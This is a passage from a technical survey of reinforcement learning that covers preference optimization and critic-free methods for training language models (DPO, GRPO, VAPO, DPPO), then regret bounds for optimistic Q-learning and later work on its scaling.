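APA did not displace PPO. A bigger departure in the same year, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a similar formula. If a policy strikes the best balance between reward and KL penalty, one can work backwards from the policy to the reward, which must be β · log[π(answer)/π_ref(answer)] plus a constant for each prompt. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the constants cancel. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

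−log σ( β · log[π(y_better)/π_ref(y_better)] − β · log[π(y_worse)/π_ref(y_worse)] )

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model. DPO also needs no critic, and it learns from a fixed set of comparisons by ordinary supervised training. It uses no part of TRPO or GAE, but it keeps RLHF's reference model.

Developers who do use reinforcement learning have kept PPO's clipping more often than GAE, mainly because GAE needs a critic, which is usually as large as the language model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has no critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio and the KL penalty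 for moving away from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO holds two copies of the model in memory where PPO needs three, and that it usually puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of the reward.

For example, if two out of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.6. Without the division by the standard deviation, these advantages would be the same as those from GAE at λ = 1 with a critic that assigns the group average to every unfinished answer.

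This simplicity has drawbacks. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct step in a wrong answer is penalized as much as the mistake. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which notes that DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, addresses the second problem by storing samples until there are enough with a non-zero advantage to fill a batch.

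ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) argues for keeping the critic and attributes the trouble to how people had been using GAE. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the weight on an error 100 tokens later is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before the answer is scored, so the final reward contributes little to the advantages of early tokens, which depend almost entirely on the critic. A critic that begins as a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT's did, is biased at first because the reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores.

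VAPO first trains the critic on complete answers from a fixed policy. It then uses two values of λ. The critic learns with λ = 1, so the final reward counts fully at every token. For the policy, the value depends on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With λ fixed at 0.95, an error influences roughly the 20 tokens before it, whatever the length of the answer. Under the new rule it influences roughly αl tokens, a constant share of the answer. (If α were 0.05, λ would be 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000.)

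On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, plain PPO scored 5 and VAPO scored 60.4, both starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model. DAPO, a successor to GRPO that has no critic, scored more than 10 points lower than VAPO. VAPO also borrows techniques from DAPO and GRPO and adds extra imitation of correct answers, so its lead over DAPO does not isolate the value of a critic. But the rise from 5 to 60.4 shows that PPO's failure on long answers was not a reason to abandon critics. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the critic's accuracy and the rule for adapting λ among the method's open problems.

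### Trust regions for text

Language models have also exposed a weakness in PPO's clipping, which slows down harmless changes to the policy and lets dangerous ones through. A robot policy may control only a handful of motors, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with two tokens. If one rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1 per cent of the total probability has moved. If another falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual range, although 19 per cent of the total probability has moved to other tokens.

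The paper's method, DPPO, blocks an update when the probabilities themselves have moved too far. Its simplest form measures the change in the sampled token's probability instead of the ratio. One experiment trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems without any trust region, and traced its collapse to at most 0.5 per cent of the updates, those that cut the probability of a token in a wrong answer by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates kept training stable.

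TRPO's original guarantee does not cover this kind of training, because its penalty contains 1/(1 − γ)² and γ is 1 here. The replacement bound in the same paper has a penalty that grows with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, keeping that penalty below 0.1 would mean moving no more than about 0.02 per cent of the probability at any token, so it is no more practical than the penalty in TRPO's theorem.

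Other researchers have returned to methods closer to TRPO. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) replace clipping with a limit on the KL divergence at each token, computed over only the most important tokens to save time. On mathematics and programming tasks, they report faster, more stable training and higher final success rates than with clipping. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a different approach that keeps the ratio but reduces a sample's weight gradually where PPO cuts it off.

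Most of these tests use problems with checkable answers, but DPPO also beat GRPO in two experiments with a reward model trained on preferences, raising the reward faster and further. One of the resulting models won about 80 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model is the judge. Neither result involved new human ratings.

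## "Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?"

Q-learning is much older than TRPO and PPO. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and in 1992 he and Peter Dayan proved that its estimates converge to the true Q-values. In *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (1993; journal version 1994), Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh gave a simpler proof. They treated each update as a noisy version of *value iteration*, a standard calculation for problems whose probabilities are known, and applied the general theory of noisy iterative methods.

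The proof requires finite numbers of states and actions and rewards with bounded variance. It also restricts the *learning rate* αₜ, the fraction of the way an estimate moves towards each new observation. For every action in every state, the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The learner must therefore keep trying every action in every state forever. The theorem gives no method for ensuring this and no estimate of how long learning takes.

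The same proof covers TD(λ), a method for estimating the value function. TD(λ) corrects an estimate by the same weighted sum of errors that GAE uses to estimate the advantage, so Jordan had worked with that sum more than twenty years before the GAE paper.

### A combination lock

Jin and colleagues asked how much reward Q-learning loses before it learns to act well. There are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and T is the total number of steps over all episodes. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H. The transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next, so the learner keeps a separate estimate Q_h(s, a) for each step h. The learner has no simulator that could place it in any state it chooses. With a simulator, exploration would be easy, because sampling every state and action equally often is already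 efficient.

The paper shows how ε-greedy exploration fails with an old problem called a combination lock. The learner starts each episode in a special state. During the first H/2 steps, one action keeps it there and any other sends it away for the rest of the episode. If it is still there at halfway, it can collect a reward of 1 on each remaining step, and there are no other rewards.

If all the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the learner first opens the lock, because it receives no reward before then. The estimates therefore don't favor any action, and the chance of opening the lock in any one episode is 1 in A^(H/2). With four actions, that is 1 in 1,024 for episodes of 10 steps, but about 1 in a trillion for episodes of 40.

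### Optimistic estimates

The remedy is to start every estimate at H, the most that an episode can pay, and always take the action with the highest estimate. An action that disappoints loses its high estimate, and the learner turns to one it has tried less. After trying action a in state s at step h for the t-th time, it makes the update

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − αₜ) · Q_h(s, a) + αₜ · [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + bₜ ]

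where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and V is the highest estimate there, or H if that is lower. The two new ingredients are

αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) and bₜ = c√(H³ι/t)

The *exploration bonus* bₜ raises the estimates of actions the learner has rarely tried and shrinks as 1/√t. Here c is a constant and ι is the logarithm of SAT/p, where p is the probability that the guarantee fails.

The theory requires a large bonus. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps, a million steps in total, and a 1 per cent chance of failure. Even with c = 1, the bonus stays above 10, the highest possible return, until the learner has tried the same action in the same state at the same step of the episode about 220 times.

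The learning rate is just as important. These are its values for H = 10, next to two common alternatives:

| | (H + 1)/(H + t) | 1/t | 1/√t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at visit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate at visit 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Rate at visit 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Rate at visit 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Weight on the latest 100 of 1,000 visits | 68% | 10% | 96% |

A rate of 1/t weights all observations so far equally. That would be ideal if they were all equally good, but the early ones include values of later states that were still close to H. A rate of 1/√t quickly reduces the weight on these early observations, but after a million visits most of the weight falls on only the last thousand or so, and the estimate stays noisy. The rate that Jin and colleagues chose puts most of the weight on roughly the latest 1/H of the visits, a share that does not shrink as data accumulate.

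### Why the errors stay under control

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, the estimates never fall below the true values. The error in an estimate is the sum of a weighted average of the errors at the next step, the sampling error from the random next states, and the bonuses. Since values go up to H and the average rests on about t/H observations, the sampling error is at most about H√(H/t), or √(H³/t), times a logarithmic factor. The bonus is large enough to cancel it. At the last step there are no later errors, so the estimates there are not below the true values, and induction extends this result backwards to the first step.

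Because the learner overestimates the best possible value, its regret can be bounded without knowing the best policy. The regret in an episode is at most the difference between the learner's estimate for the starting state and the value its policy actually achieves from there. A large regret therefore requires a large overestimate, and acting on an overestimate produces the data that correct it.

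Errors could still grow as they pass from step to step. Jin and colleagues show that, summed over all episodes, the overestimate at one step is at most 1 + 1/H times the overestimate at the next, plus the bonuses and some noise that mostly averages out. The factor 1 + 1/H is the total weight that a single observation receives in all later updates. For H = 10, ten steps multiply an error by at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59. The multiplier stays below e, about 2.72, for any episode length.

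With a rate of 1/t, the total weight of the i-th observation would be 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + …, which grows without limit, and multiplying such factors over H steps gives a bound that is exponential in H. Yet 1/t satisfies the conditions of the 1994 theorem, while 1/√t does not, because the sum of its squares is infinite. A convergence guarantee can therefore be of little help in choosing a learning rate.

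It remains to add up the bonuses. Over all episodes, the learner makes T/H visits at each step, spread over SA state-action pairs. The sum of the bonuses is largest when the learner spreads these visits evenly, which gives about √(H²SAT) for each step and √(H⁴SAT) for all H steps.

### The bounds in numbers

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper proves three bounds on regret:

- With the simple bonus, regret is at most √(H⁴SAT).
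- With a refined bonus, it is at most √(H³SAT) + √(H⁹S³A³).
- For any algorithm, there are problems where regret is at least √(H²SAT).

The refined bonus uses the measured variance of the next state's value instead of assuming the largest possible variance. An episode's total reward is never more than H, so the variances of its steps add up to at most H² on average. Assuming the largest variance at every step would give a total of H³, because the value can vary by as much as H at each of the H steps. The refined bonus therefore lowers the regret bound by a factor of √H, leaving it another √H above the lower bound.

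When regret grows as √T, running the learner four times as long halves its average loss per step. Jin and colleagues compare their method with delayed Q-learning, an earlier model-free method whose regret is of order T^(4/5), so halving its average loss requires running it 32 times as long.

The second term of the refined bound does not grow with T, but it is very large. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, it is 8 million, and the leading term overtakes it only after H⁶S²A² = 1.6 billion steps, or 160 million episodes. Jin and colleagues did not know whether this term is unavoidable or comes from their method of proof. The refined bonus is at most a constant times the simple one, so the simple bound also applies to the refined version, up to a constant. But that bound falls below T, the maximum possible regret, only after 400,000 steps. Including the constants and logarithms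 would probably raise both step counts.

Q-learning uses less memory and computing time than model-based methods. It stores about SAH numbers, whereas a model needs a probability for every possible next state, or S²AH numbers. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 40,000 numbers against 40 million. Q-learning's computing time per step does not grow with the number of states, while that of UCBVI, a leading model-based method from 2017, grows as S²A.

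### What the reviewers thought

The NeurIPS conference accepted "Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?" in 2018 and published three reviews of it, two of them critical. One reviewer disputed the paper's claim to the first √T bound for a model-free method. RLSVI already had one, although it applied to the average over a range of problems and not to the worst case. Both critical reviewers thought the analysis was very close to that of UCBVI, which also adds bonuses to Q-values, and asked what made one method model-free and the other model-based.

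Jin and colleagues replied by defining a method as model-free if it always needs less memory than the model itself would take. The first reviewer then raised the score from 5 to 6, on the understanding that the published paper would include the changes. The second still doubted that the memory saving mattered much and thought UCBVI might achieve it too. The third liked how close the method was to ordinary Q-learning and favoured acceptance, but was unsure how new the result was.

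Later papers use the definition to compare methods. The objection to the paper's advice for practitioners remains reasonable. Jin and colleagues recommended a learning rate of order H/t, and the first critic replied that it probably makes sense only for a table with separate entries for each step of the episode. People who train neural networks tune the learning rate over a wide range anyway. It is also unclear how to initialize a neural network with optimistic values, because changing its estimate for one state changes its estimates for others.

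### Closing the gap

The remaining factor of √H comes from the learning rate. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition*, point out that the method effectively learns from only the latest 1/H of its data, because older observations contain outdated values. They split each value into a reference value, which the learner estimates roughly and then freezes, and a small remainder. A frozen reference can't go out of date, so every observation helps to estimate its average over next states. The learner still estimates the remainder from recent data, but the remainder is so small that the noise hardly matters. The resulting regret, √(H²SAT), matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

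This holds only for very large T. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large, and reduce the requirement with a method that freezes the reference earlier. Their learner keeps two sets of estimates, one too high and one too low, which help it decide when the reference is good enough. Here are their thresholds, again with figures for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps:

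| Method | Steps needed for optimal regret | In the example | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (model-based) | S³AH⁶ | 4 billion | S²AH |
| Jin and colleagues, either bonus | never | never | SAH |
| Zhang and colleagues | S⁶A⁴H²⁸ | 2.6 × 10³⁶ | SAH |
| UCB-M-Q | SAH⁶ | 40 million | S²AH |
| Li and colleagues | SAH¹⁰ | 400 billion | SAH |

UCB-M-Q is a variant of Q-learning that uses as much memory as a model. In this small example, the method of Li and colleagues needs a hundred times as many steps as UCBVI. It does better than UCBVI when there are more than H² states, which is 100 here, and its advantage grows quickly as the number of states increases further. Model-free methods can therefore match model-based ones in the long run, but not yet with every amount of data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as a difference between the two approaches.

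Researchers also still study the original algorithm, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents as a standard method. The √T bounds describe the worst case, in which the best action may be only slightly better than the next. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) analyses the simple-bonus version for problems with clearer differences between actions, where regret grows only with the logarithm of T. If each state has only a few best actions, the new bound is as good as possible for this type of algorithm, apart from powers of H.

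*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) replaces bonuses with random sampling. The learner draws each Q-value from a bell curve that reflects its uncertainty, so a little-known action sometimes looks best and gets tried. This kind of exploration often works better than bonuses in practice. The method's regret bound is H²√(SAT), the same as the 2018 bound for the simple bonus.

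### Larger problems

All these guarantees become useless when there are too many states to visit. The lower bound contains √S, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence without some assumption about how states resemble one another. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that d known features describe each state and action, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. The Q-values of every policy are then linear too. Jordan is the last of the paper's four authors.

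Their learner fits the Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus of β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the list of features, Λ summarizes the features seen so far, and β scales the bonus. The bonus is large for combinations of features that have rarely occurred, even in states the learner hasn't visited before. Regret is at most √(d³H³T), regardless of the number of states. This was the first method for the linear setting to keep both data and computing time within reasonable limits without a simulator or further assumptions.

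A table is a special case of the linear model with one feature for each state and action, and there the bound is SA times worse than the leading term of the refined Q-learning bound, or 40 times worse in the small example. The learner also stores its past data and refits the Q-values every episode, so it needs more memory than Q-learning. If the true probabilities differ from linear ones by up to ζ, the regret bound gains a term of order ζdHT, which grows in proportion to T. With 40 features and 10 steps, an error of 0.0025 makes the bound meaningless.

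Jordan returned to the subject in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Muehlebach, He and Jordan, 2025). The paper drops the episodes, so the learner can never start again, and allows continuous states and actions. The learner has a set of candidate models of its environment. At regular intervals it picks one at random, favouring those that have predicted best so far, and follows a policy suited to that model. It also adds noise to its actions so that it can keep using the data to tell the candidates apart.

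If the models have p parameters and each action consists of d numbers, regret over N steps is of order √(dNp). The models may be neural networks, but the guarantee doesn't cover deep Q-learning, because the networks model the environment rather than the Q-values. For a network with a million parameters, the average regret per step becomes small only after many millions of steps. The analysis also assumes that one of the candidate models is correct, or close to it, and that the learner can find a good policy for any candidate. Muehlebach and colleagues suggest using PPO with a simulator to find these policies.

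### Deep Q-learning over long horizons

The 2018 theorem does not cover Q-learning with a neural network. The algorithm's bonus depends on visit counts, and in a large problem most states never occur twice. The limit of 2.72 on error growth also depends on separate table entries with their own learning rates.

Recent experiments suggest that errors do build up in neural networks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested deep Q-learning on a different combination lock, with 256 to 4,096 states, where a wrong action sends the learner back to the start. They supplied data on every state and action, so exploration played no part. One version learned from the estimated value one step ahead, the other from 64 steps ahead. As the lock grew longer, the one-step version deteriorated faster. It fitted its own targets about as well as the other, but its Q-values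 were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little or not at all.

They also trained four standard methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. All four methods failed completely at the hardest of the four tasks, which involves moving eight cubes, and a network with 591 million parameters did not solve it either. Learning from values several steps ahead improved the results on many of the tasks, but inaccurate Q-values only partly explain the failures, because one of the failing methods was pure imitation, which has no Q-values. On the eight-cube task, the learner needed a policy that first chose intermediate goals.

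In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, also from 2025, Seohong Park concludes that current Q-learning methods do not scale well to tasks that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, including those with language models, came from other methods. Errors accumulate less in PPO because GAE uses rewards from many steps ahead. But PPO needs fresh data from its current policy, which is expensive to collect with real robots. Q-learning can reuse old data, and a robot dog has learned to walk with it in 20 minutes.

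Park thinks the problem is worth solving and expects that it will take new algorithms, not just more data and larger networks. Looking 64 steps ahead shortens the chain of updates by a constant factor, but the chain still grows with the length of the task. In *RL without TD learning*, Park (2025) proposes dividing a long task into shorter ones and combining their values. If each stage joins two halves, a 1,000-step task needs about ten stages, whereas one-step Q-learning passes its errors through a thousand updates.
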